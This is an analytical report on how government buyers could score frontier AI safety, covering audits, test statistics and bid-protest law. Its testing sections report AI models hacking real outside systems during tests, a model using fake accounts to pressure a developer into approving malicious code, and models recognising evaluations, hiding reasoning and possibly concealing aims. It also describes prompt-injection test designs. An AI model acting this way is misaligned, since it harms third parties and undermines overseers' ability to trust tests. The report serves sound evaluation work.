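If the agency makes a satisfactory audit at AAL-1 a pass/fail requirement, Cedar is out, and Birch beats Alder because it is cheaper. Alder gains nothing from its extra months of auditing, and the agency buys the model with the most failures, from the company with the worst practices. If the agency requires AAL-2, only Alder is left, and it has little reason to cut its price in the final proposal revision.

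The gate's advantage is simplicity, because evaluators check only the report's level, scope and conclusion, much as the Defense Department checks cybersecurity certificates, and don't have to judge the audit's quality. It works best when most serious bidders can already meet it. Most may soon be able to meet a requirement for some kind of audit, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). But hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee any particular depth of audit. Requiring a certificate might also unlawfully narrow the competition.

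**An audit level as a scored factor.** Suppose the agency rates AAL-2 "outstanding", AAL-1 "acceptable" and no audit "marginal". Cedar stays in the competition, and the official must decide whether Alder's better rating is worth paying $4 million more than Birch's price or $8 million more than Cedar's. Alder now has a reason to pay for the deeper audit. If the contract would bring a $20 million profit, a $1 million audit pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by at least five percentage points.

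Alder would get the same "outstanding" rating even if its auditor had spent seven months establishing that its safeguards were useless. Rating the findings instead could also mislead evaluators. Alder's report mentions three broken release rules, while Birch's mentions none because its auditor accepted the company's claims without checking them. An evaluator who only counted weaknesses would prefer Birch, and developers would learn to buy shallow audits.

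A better factor would score each important claim separately. Evaluators would record whether the auditor confirmed the claim, contradicted it or did not examine it, and would give no credit for unexamined claims. Alder would then get full credit for its safeguards and partial credit for its release rules, while Birch would get no credit for its release rules. This takes more work than reading a level off the cover, but evaluators would be rating evidence about safety instead of the size of the developer's audit budget.

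If the government tests every model, Cedar's behaviour is rated "outstanding", Alder's "good" and Birch's "acceptable", using the rating bands from the earlier model factor. Cedar also has the lowest price, so it wins. The gap between Cedar and Alder may be luck, since two equally safe models would differ by three or more failures about 40% of the time in samples like these. Still, this design treats all three bidders alike, and Cedar doesn't need money or contacts to get an audit.

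The agency has now chosen Cedar, whose model has weak biological safeguards. If CAISI also tested those safeguards, Cedar would do badly and Alder would probably come out ahead, but no contracting officer can count on getting that test. Even a perfect set of tests would not reveal that Birch ignores its release rules.

The benefits agency would probably do best to combine the last two designs. It can test the assistant's behaviour itself, which is cheaper and lets it design the tests for its own purposes, and use the audit score for misuse safeguards and company practices. For an agency that can't run good tests, a gate at AAL-1 is better than nothing, as long as the agency doesn't treat a pass as a finding that the developer is safe.

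### Who pays the auditor

The most familiar objection is that developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Financial auditing gives good reason to worry about this. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor also needs the developer's cooperation to see its next model, so it could lose access as well as fees if it writes a harsh report.

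Scoring audits could give developers more reason to seek favourable reports, because such reports would help them win contracts. A developer might hire several auditors and submit only the most favourable report. An RFP could discourage this by requiring bidders to list every safety audit they began in the past two years, including any they abandoned, and to let the agency talk to the auditors.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or have other significant business with them. It also says evaluators should have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These rules would help protect auditors' independence, but an auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope for more work the next year.

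Other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client pays more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit may be impractical for frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI. They would prefer that the money came from other sources, such as insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, and they say that AAL-3 auditors must not take payment from the companies they audit.

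A government buyer could also pay for the audit. The benefits agency might reasonably hesitate to spend $3 million auditing three finalists at AAL-2, but GSA could commission one audit of each major developer and share it with every agency. On the paper's lowest estimate, auditing six companies would cost roughly $6 million a year. The developers would still have to grant access, but the auditor's next contract would depend on satisfying the government.

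Somebody also has to judge the auditors. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks who audits them under the White House agreement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, with power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Until something like it exists, contracting officers would have to judge each auditor's competence themselves.

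Bad audits could do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly constructed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This is plausible, because Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court among the benefits to developers. A company whose model caused a disaster could point to a clean AAL-1 report and to the agency that gave it credit for that report. An audit report should therefore state prominently what the auditor did not examine.

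### Too few auditors

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems, where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit for far more than their fee.

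Whether the field has enough auditors depends on how agencies share the work. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes eight people six months, or four person-years. Auditing six developers once a year would take 24 person-years, which the field could probably manage. If 30 agencies each demanded fresh audits from three bidders, the audits would take 360 person-years, and many would be rushed or never happen. Agencies should therefore accept one recent audit of each developer and test only what is specific to their own purchase.

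Sharing doesn't solve the problem for a newcomer like Cedar. OpenAI and Anthropic already have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, and a fully booked auditor will probably serve them first. An agency could let Cedar submit the results of a government test in place of an audit, or give it time to complete an audit before final proposal revisions. Larger professional firms may enter the market once agencies start rewarding audits, but they would need to hire or borrow specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

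### Findings that expire or that evaluators can't read

An audit describes a developer at a particular time. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If Birch's auditor finished in March and Birch replaced its model in May, the agency would be scoring an audit of a model it could no longer buy.

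Brundage and colleagues reply that some audit findings should stay valid longer than others. An auditor might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review a training run or a release when it happens, and use automated monitoring for everyday behaviour. Each conclusion would state the model version, safety settings and kind of deployment it depended on, and would lapse if any of these changed materially. By this reasoning, an audit of Alder's release practices would still be informative after two new models, whereas a government test of the old model would not.

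The agency can write this into the contract. GSA's clause already requires notice within seven days when a change weakens guardrails. The benefits agency could also require the developer to tell the auditor at the same time, and to renew the audit every year and after any major new model. Auditors would need to agree on what counts as a material change, which has no settled definition yet.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Under the paper's proposal, the developer's board and senior executives would get the full report, some government bodies might get a lightly redacted one, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Suppose Alder gives the agency a four-page summary that says its safeguards withstood "strong attacks" by experts. Evaluators who don't know what the experts tried are again rating a description, although someone other than the bidder now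 vouches for it.

An agency could give full credit only to bidders that submit the fuller version. Agencies already handle trade secrets in proposals, so commercial confidentiality alone is a weak reason to withhold it. Details of how to make a pathogen are different, because few evaluators should see them or would understand them. A specialist from CAISSI could read that part and advise the evaluators, if the centre agreed.

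Even a redacted report can be useful if it follows a standard form. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, what it excluded and why, including any refusal of access. If Alder's auditor asked for the incident log and Alder refused, the evaluators should be able to see the refusal in the report without reading the log. They could then ask Alder about it in negotiations.

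## Which safety properties a buyer can test before award

Before awarding a contract, an agency has perhaps a few weeks, an ordinary user's access to each bidder's model, and whatever experts it can borrow. With these it can measure some safety properties well but learn almost nothing about others. People who disagree about scoring safety often have different properties in mind.

| Property | Test | Access needed | What a pass shows |
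|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Questions with known answers, and some with none | Ordinary use of the version on offer | The model rarely invents answers to questions like these |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that resemble them | Ordinary use, with the agency's settings | It refuses requests worded like these and still does its job |
| Resistance to manipulation | Skilled attackers with a fixed number of hours | Ordinary use, plus control of the documents the system reads | These attackers failed in the time they had |
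| Dangerous capability | Specialist tasks, or trials of people working with and without the model | A version with its safeguards off, and experts in the field | Testers could not get dangerous help with the methods they tried |
| Behaviour as an agent | Long tasks in a sealed copy of the agency's systems | The model with its tools, and complete logs | It kept to the rules in that copy |
| Hidden aims | No decisive test, only clues from behaviour and from the model's internals | Internals, training records and unreleased results | Little, if the model can recognise tests |
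| The developer's practices | Reading records and interviewing staff | The company's files and people | The company followed its rules in the cases sampled |
| Future versions | None | None, because the model does not exist yet | Nothing |

### How often models guess

False answers are the easiest of these to measure, and sellers differ a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for the two GPT-6.2 models, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

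| Model | Seller | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 59% |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, so this comparison is not quite like-for-like. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), "high" was the highest setting Argon offered, but one company's "high" may not match another's. The settings probably don't explain most of the gap, since models also differ widely at the same setting. At max effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An agency running its own test should use the setting it intends to pay for.

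The model with the lower rate is not always the better choice. Per 1,000 questions, Argon gave 480 right answers and about 21 wrong ones, while Carbon gave 580 right and about 46 wrong. Carbon's 100 extra right answers therefore came with about 25 extra wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good, Argon is the better model. That may well be true for a benefits agency, where a wrong answer can cost somebody a month's rent and "I don't know, please ask a caseworker" only means a phone call. Artificial Analysis' combined score puts Carbon ahead, 54 to 46, which is roughly the result of subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones.

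The agency would still need its own questions. The original test covered general knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the benefits assistant will mostly answer from the agency's rulebook. The agency could write 500 questions that sound reasonable but that the rulebook doesn't answer. A model that guesses 4% of the time would invent about 20 answers and one that guesses 11% about 55, a difference much too large to be luck. The agency should also keep the questions private. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its test in October, it removed the questions it had made public.

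A good public score also doesn't help if the agency can't buy the model. At the time of these results, Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

### Refusals and attacks

To test refusals, the agency can send each model a few hundred harmful requests, together with harmless ones that look similar. For example, the model should refuse to help a man keep collecting his dead mother's pension, but it should explain how to report her death. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get full marks. A pass is evidence of how the model handles requests worded roughly like the ones in the test, in the languages tested. It is weaker evidence of how the model responds when people rephrase a request after the first refusal.

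To test whether a model resists manipulation, the agency can hire people to try to manipulate it. They might invent a cover story, or hide instructions to the assistant in a letter that an applicant uploads. The agency can give them, say, 40 hours with each model and count how often they succeed. If the same people attack three models in turn, they will have learned a good deal by the third, so the agency should use several teams and vary the order.

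The results are easy to misread because the same percentage can describe different weaknesses. Suppose a model resists 98% of attacks, the figure that the imaginary bidder advertised earlier. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, somebody who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The 2% might instead consist of a few particular tricks that work every time. Then most attackers would fail however long they kept trying, until somebody posted a working trick online. A buyer would want to know which weakness the model has.

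### What a run without failures proves

Buyers usually care most about failures that are rare and serious, and tests are bad at ruling these out. Suppose the assistant fails in each conversation with probability *p*, independently of every other conversation. The chance that *n* test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the agency would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. So

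(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests, all without a failure | Failure rate this supports |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 2,000 | Below 1.5 per 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million |

In the model safety factor, the benefits agency rated a bidder "outstanding" if it had fewer than 2 serious failures per 1,000 in a test of 2,000 conversations, which allows up to three failures. An agency that wanted 95% confidence that the *true* rate was below 2 per 1,000 would have to require zero failures, because a single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/2,000, or 2.4 per 1,000. The measured rates are still a reasonable way to compare bidders, provided the official doesn't describe them as guarantees.

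A bidder with no failures in 2,000 tests might still cause 45 serious failures a year across the 30,000 difficult conversations the agency expects. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take three million test conversations. At three minutes each, the agency's staff would need 150,000 hours to grade them, or about 75 years of one person's work. Software could do most of the grading, but only for failures it can detect, and somebody would still have to come up with enough distinct conversations.

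### Why real use is less kind than the formula

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each test is drawn independently from the conversations the assistant will have in use. Test conversations usually aren't independent, because people write them in batches. Suppose the agency writes its 2,000 conversations as 50 variations on each of 40 stories. If the assistant handles one variation well, it will probably handle the other 49 well too, so they add less information than 49 new stories would. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variations per story and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With *r* at 0.2, the 2,000 conversations give about as much information as 185 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.15% to about 1.6%.

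Failures in use also tend to occur in clusters. When the government changes an age limit and nobody updates the assistant, it gives the same wrong answer to every applicant near that age. When somebody finds a way to extract another person's record, a thousand people may try it within days. The agency could therefore estimate the average failure rate for March accurately and still be unable to predict the rate for April.

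Rates also depend heavily on the circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which works out at one incident per 120 million. But many of those transcripts came from quite different kinds of work. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber test, found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000. (That search missed a batch of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.)

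Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a much higher rate in a separate set of cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The three rates don't measure the same thing, because the models and the definitions of an incident differ. Still, a buyer who knew only that Anthropic had found four incidents in 481 million transcripts would hardly have expected nine in 43 runs.

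### Dangerous capability

The 3/*n* rule doesn't help with dangerous capability, which isn't a rate. Somebody who wants to build a weapon needs only one method that works and can spend months looking for it. Testers therefore try to find the most that a model can do, normally with its safeguards turned off. The benefits agency would need a version of the model without safeguards, which a bidder might reasonably refuse to hand over. It would also need people who could tell a useful answer about pathogens from a merely plausible one.

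These tests measure the model, but the agency is buying a product with safeguards. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the result of 9 in 43 doesn't predict how a customer's assistant would behave. A buyer needs to find out whether experts can get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards off. If they can't, the strength of the safeguards matters much less. If they can, nearly everything depends on the safeguards, and the buyer should also find out how long skilled attackers took to get past them.

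The value of a pass depends on how hard the testers looked for failures. Two system cards might use the same sentence to say that testers found nothing, even though one test involved two specialists for three days and the other involved twelve for two months. An agency that can't run these tests can at least require bidders to state the hours spent, the testers' qualifications and whether the safeguards were on.

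### Behaviour as an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software. If the benefits assistant could change applicants' records as well as draft letters, the agency would want to know whether it changed the wrong record or gave itself permissions it shouldn't have. The agency could build an isolated copy of its case system, fill it with invented applicants and set each bidder's agent a few hundred tasks. Some tasks should be easier to finish by breaking a rule. For instance, a task might be impossible to finish without a supervisor's approval, with the supervisor's password stored in a shared folder.

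Counting known violations will not catch everything. The AISI test asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. A tester who listed forbidden actions beforehand would probably not have included this one. A person or another AI system therefore has to read the logs for problems that nobody listed in advance.

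AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did then, but it has since stopped doing so. A civilian agency with less experience should seal its test environment, although a model may find it easier to recognise a sealed environment full of invented people as a test.

### When models recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate its safety, and the bidder may not know by how much. The agency can roughly correct for this when testing for ordinary failures. Suppose the model recognises 40% of the agency's 2,000 test conversations and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,200 count as evidence, so if the run produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per 1,000. Even that bound is probably too low, because the conversations most likely to draw out misbehaviour are also likely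 to look most like tests.

Tests for hidden aims may have almost no value, because a model that has such aims may recognise the tests. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing an aim. A model without a hidden aim passes the tests 99% of the time, and a model with one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises them. After a pass, the agency should lower its estimate from 10% to about 9.2%. If a concealing model passed only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate to about 1.1%. The agency therefore needs to know how often a deceptive model would pass, but nobody can give it that figure.

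Developers have some evidence of how often models recognise tests. In its behavioural audits, Anthropic looked for this awareness using tools that examine a model's internal activity. A second AI system then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness appeared to shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might play along with a scenario it considers fictional and behave worse than it would in real life, and a buyer can't adjust a score without knowing which.

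Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. Either would produce the same good results. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about test recognition, which might weaken the company's assessment of the model's aims. METR's confidence in that case came partly from the public already using the model, a reassurance an agency wouldn't have when considering a model released last week.

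### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a neural network's internal workings, might eventually overcome this problem. A model may behave the same in tests and in use but still differ internally between the two, and researchers might be able to detect that difference. If interpretability tools were reliable, a developer could submit the results as evidence about a model's hidden aims, and evaluators could score that evidence.

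Interpretability tools aren't reliable enough yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing goal of understanding models completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but Lindsey's team does not think they are dependable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move by December 2025. The tools' limited reliability also affects the 43% figure, which depends on the same kind of tool.

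A cheaper method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may be becoming less reliable. Lindsey says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agency could ask bidders for these reasoning logs, but a log that shows no problems will be weaker evidence of safety if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

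The benefits agency could not use interpretability tools itself, because it would need access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely, and specialist researchers, whom very few organisations employ. It could only score findings from the developer or from an auditor with enough access.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how far an expert outsider can verify a developer's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that their developers did not intend. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists ways it might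 be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they saw more than the public did, but not much more. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and changed none of their conclusions. This arrangement is fairly typical of the field. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

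Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to have the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

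An agency that had read only the public report would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. It would also have been wrong to treat "low risk" as a lasting property of the company's products. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do serious damage, that reassurance no longer applies once the company releases one that is, which could happen during the benefits agency's five-year contract.

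METR has since had better access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). The following month, METR published two documents on a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

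That disagreement is useful, and METR would have found it harder to reach from published material. But a contracting officer couldn't check the reasoning behind METR's broader conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator who gave the company a good rating because of the review would be trusting METR's judgment, which may be sensible, rather than scoring a test result.

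Comparing two developers would be even harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Cotra writes that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If Anthropic calls hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and a rival calls it "remote", an official has no good basis for deciding which bidder is safer. METR's reviewers could examine one company's argument in detail, but an evaluation team with three proposals and two weeks could not do the same for each.

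### The company and its next model

The developer's practices are easier to investigate than hidden aims, because they leave records. If a company says it tests every model before release, somebody with access can pick ten releases and look for the test results and their dates. The agency can't do this from a proposal, but an AAL-2 auditor could. Several developers will cooperate with outsiders to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that they use internally. To compare bidders, an agency would do better with assessments of this kind, made by the same people over the same period, than with whatever each bidder chose to commission.

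Each new model needs testing, however good the company's record on testing is. Artificial Analysis reported on Argon on 30 September and on Carbon four weeks later. Carbon was better overall, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. The rate also rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agency that had chosen either company for its low hallucination rate might have found the advantage smaller after the first update.

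The agency can use its contractual right to rerun the competition's tests on each new version and compare the results with the originals. To do this, it must save the questions, settings and grading instructions, and keep the questions secret from the winning bidder until the contract ends.

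## What the law allows evaluators to do with untested claims

American law lets evaluators give credit for an untested safety claim if they stick to the published factors, treat bidders alike, record their reasons and have no good evidence that the claim is false. Under European law, a buyer may use an award criterion only if it has some way of checking what bidders say about it. A factor that the buyer cannot check would therefore probably survive a bid protest in the United States, but could make a European competition unlawful.

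### What a losing bidder can complain about

GAO's *Exail Inc* (2026) gives the usual test, which is whether the agency's judgment was reasonable and consistent with the published criteria and the law. GAO does not score the proposals again, so an evaluator's "good" rating for a doubtful safety plan can still stand if it meets that test, even if the rating is wrong.

Evaluators may consider things the RFP does not list if they relate reasonably to a factor it does list. If the benefits agency publishes a factor called "resistance to misuse", its evaluators can mark a bidder down for using inexperienced testers, but probably not for tactless letters. Agencies still lose protests on this point. In GAO's *Veterans Management Services, Inc* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lost because it had not evaluated past performance as its solicitation described.

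A bidder that complains of unequal treatment must show that the difference in ratings did not come from a difference between the proposals. This is hard to show. In 2026, a company called Veros protested another VA award, for services that included software to check home appraisals. The winner wrote that 16 of the top 20 mortgage lenders used its valuation software, and evaluators recorded a "significant strength". Veros wrote that "top national lenders, credit unions and banks" used its own, and received no comparable strength. GAO upheld both findings because the winner had given a number and Veros had not. An AI developer's lawyers would conclude that "our model resisted 98% of attacks" will earn a better rating than "our model is highly resistant to attack", even if nobody has checked the figure.

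Veros won its protest on a different point. The VA had credited the winning bidder with records management and training that a government office appeared to have done itself, and it had not explained why the bidder's other contracts were relevant. It then treated the two companies as equal on past performance and chose mainly on price. GAO recommended a new, properly documented evaluation. Evaluators scoring a safety factor therefore need to write down which part of the safety plan persuaded them and why, not just that the plan is strong.

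GAO (2025) reports that it upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits in fiscal year 2025, or 14%, most commonly because the agency's technical evaluation was unreasonable. But about half of all protesters got some relief, since agencies often correct a mistake before GAO rules.

### When a promise is enough

In 1996 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sought a telephone and data network for military users across Hawaii. The agency set 1,350 performance requirements and limited technical proposals to 800 pages, which left bidders little more than half a page per requirement. To pass a requirement, a bidder had to commit to meeting it and give some evidence that its solution was feasible. AT&T passed them all and won. GTE, the only other bidder, protested that AT&T had not shown how it would comply.

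Some of AT&T's promises depended on software that its supplier, Lucent, had not yet released. The evaluators accepted them because AT&T had committed to providing the features, Lucent had confirmed this in a letter, and AT&T had installed similar switches on other military networks. GAO's *GTE Hawaiian Telephone Company, Inc* (1997) found this reasonable because nobody could fully explain 1,350 items in 800 pages. GTE's own proposal also relied on unreleased software, which probably weakened its case.

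DISA took its doubts into account. It rated AT&T's technical risk "moderate to high" and gave its technical proposal 4.20 points, against 6.13 for GTE's. It then estimated that AT&T's extra risk would cost the government about $1.1 million. Since AT&T's price was $74 million lower, the official making the award reasoned that AT&T would be the better value even if the risk cost ten times that much. GAO accepted this approach, so an agency may treat a promise as enough to meet a requirement and still score the risk that the bidder will break it.

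An agency buying frontier AI could do the same with some claims. Suppose a developer promises that its assistant will pass messages about self-harm to a human within five minutes, and shows that the current version takes eight. The evaluators could accept the promise, record a moderate risk and test the finished system before paying for it. DISA had similarly planned extensive acceptance tests, and AT&T would receive no money until the service worked. Neither protection helps much with a promise that a model has no dangerous capabilities, because a model with such capabilities can still pass the acceptance test and earn its developer full payment. GTE Hawaiian might allow evaluators to accept such a promise, but they would lack much of what made DISA's decision sensible.

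### When evidence contradicts the promise

Under GAO's *Carson Helicopter Services, Inc* (2007), an agency may not take at face value a bidder's promise to meet a material requirement if significant contrary evidence should make it doubt that the bidder will or can comply. This applies to evidence the evaluators knew about or reasonably should have known about. GAO traced the rule to decisions from 1992 and 1993.

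The 1992 case concerned breathing apparatus for Air Force firefighters, which could weigh no more than 35 pounds. National Draeger's proposal addressed virtually every specification except the weight, and the Air Force took the company's silence as agreement. GAO upheld two rivals' protests. When Draeger objected that its equipment did meet the limit, GAO replied in *National Draeger, Inc* (1992) that it had never found the equipment too heavy. GAO explained that the omission gave the Air Force reason to doubt what Draeger was offering, and the Air Force should have made sure. An agency that requires safeguards against biological misuse should be similarly suspicious of a developer that reports tests for everything except those safeguards.

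In GAO's *SeaBeam Instruments, Inc.* decision (1993), the winning bidder, SIMRAD, had promised the Navy a sonar system made mostly from American components, but the cost breakdown in its proposal showed that foreign parts made up nearly 68% of its direct material costs. The Navy argued that it had collected the breakdown only to judge whether the price was fair. GAO held that the Navy could not use the figures to judge the price and ignore what they implied about SIMRAD's promise.

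Carson lost a contract to a cheaper bidder, Croman, to fight wildfires at an Army training centre in Washington State. The helicopter had to carry 1,000 gallons of water, and Croman calculated that its helicopter could lift 1,001. The Army's evaluator, a fire chief, checked the arithmetic and found it correct. But Croman had used the manufacturer's chart for hovering within 10 feet of the ground, where a helicopter can lift more, and its bucket hung from a line about 150 feet long. On Carson's reading of the right chart, the helicopter could lift at least 2,000 pounds less, which would have cut the load to about 760 gallons. GAO upheld the protest because someone familiar with helicopters would have noticed the problem. (Carson is the company whose own false weight figures came to light after a fatal crash the following year.)

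The Army also argued that Croman's helicopter had since carried 1,000 gallons on the job. GAO rejected this argument because the RFP required bidders to prove their payload in their proposals by following the manufacturer's requirements, and Croman had not. Once an agency asks for a particular kind of proof, it can't excuse the winner from providing it just because the claim may turn out to be true.

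System cards could easily become the AI equivalent of SIMRAD's cost breakdown. Agencies already collect them for a different purpose, under OMB's rules on truthfulness and bias. If a bidder promises that its assistant will never disclose personal data, but its card records that testers extracted some in 6% of attempts, the evaluators can't ignore the card when they rate the promise. After Carson, they also can't use their own lack of expertise as a defense. A benefits agency whose evaluators can't read a system card might well lose a protest over something an AI specialist would have spotted.

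It is less clear what evaluators must do about evidence outside the proposal, such as a published test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Exail*, GAO repeated that evaluators may use outside information but don't have to. A rival bidder could argue that they should have known about a widely reported test. In both *Carson* and *SeaBeam*, though, the evidence was in papers the evaluators already had.

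### Giving no credit for assurances

Evaluators can discount a bidder's claim without evidence that it is false. In a competition for Navy sonar support, PubKGroup reports, GAO upheld a weakness assigned to a bidder because its proposed approach was untested. In another case, the Defense Logistics Agency rejected a COVID test kit that lacked control swabs. The company had certified that it would supply a fully compliant kit, but according to PubKGroup, GAO considered the certification meaningless.

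An agency can also announce this policy in advance. Wifcon, a website that collects procurement decisions, quotes a Navy RFP warning that statements such as "the Offeror understands and complies" were inadequate. One bidder still restated a requirement in the cover letter to its 500-page proposal. The Navy rejected the proposal for that and other failures to follow instructions, and GAO found the rejection reasonable. A similar warning would help an agency reject safety plans that only restate requirements or promise to meet them.

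An agency that wants proof has some choice about what to accept. In the *Exail* protest, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was buying uncrewed survey boats and wanted a design already demonstrated in real conditions. The winner relied partly on modelling and simulation. NOAA said that sending a boat into a severe storm just to prove it could cope would make no sense, and GAO agreed that simulation could supply some of the proof. By the same reasoning, an AI buyer could presumably accept tests in a sealed copy of its systems.

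If the agency runs its own tests, it has to run them properly. In another protest about firefighters' breathing apparatus, GAO ruled against the Navy because its test equipment did not meet the specification, the fault affected how one company's prototype worked, and the Navy never completed a valid test. A developer could make the same complaint if the benefits agency tested the developer's model on the wrong effort setting.

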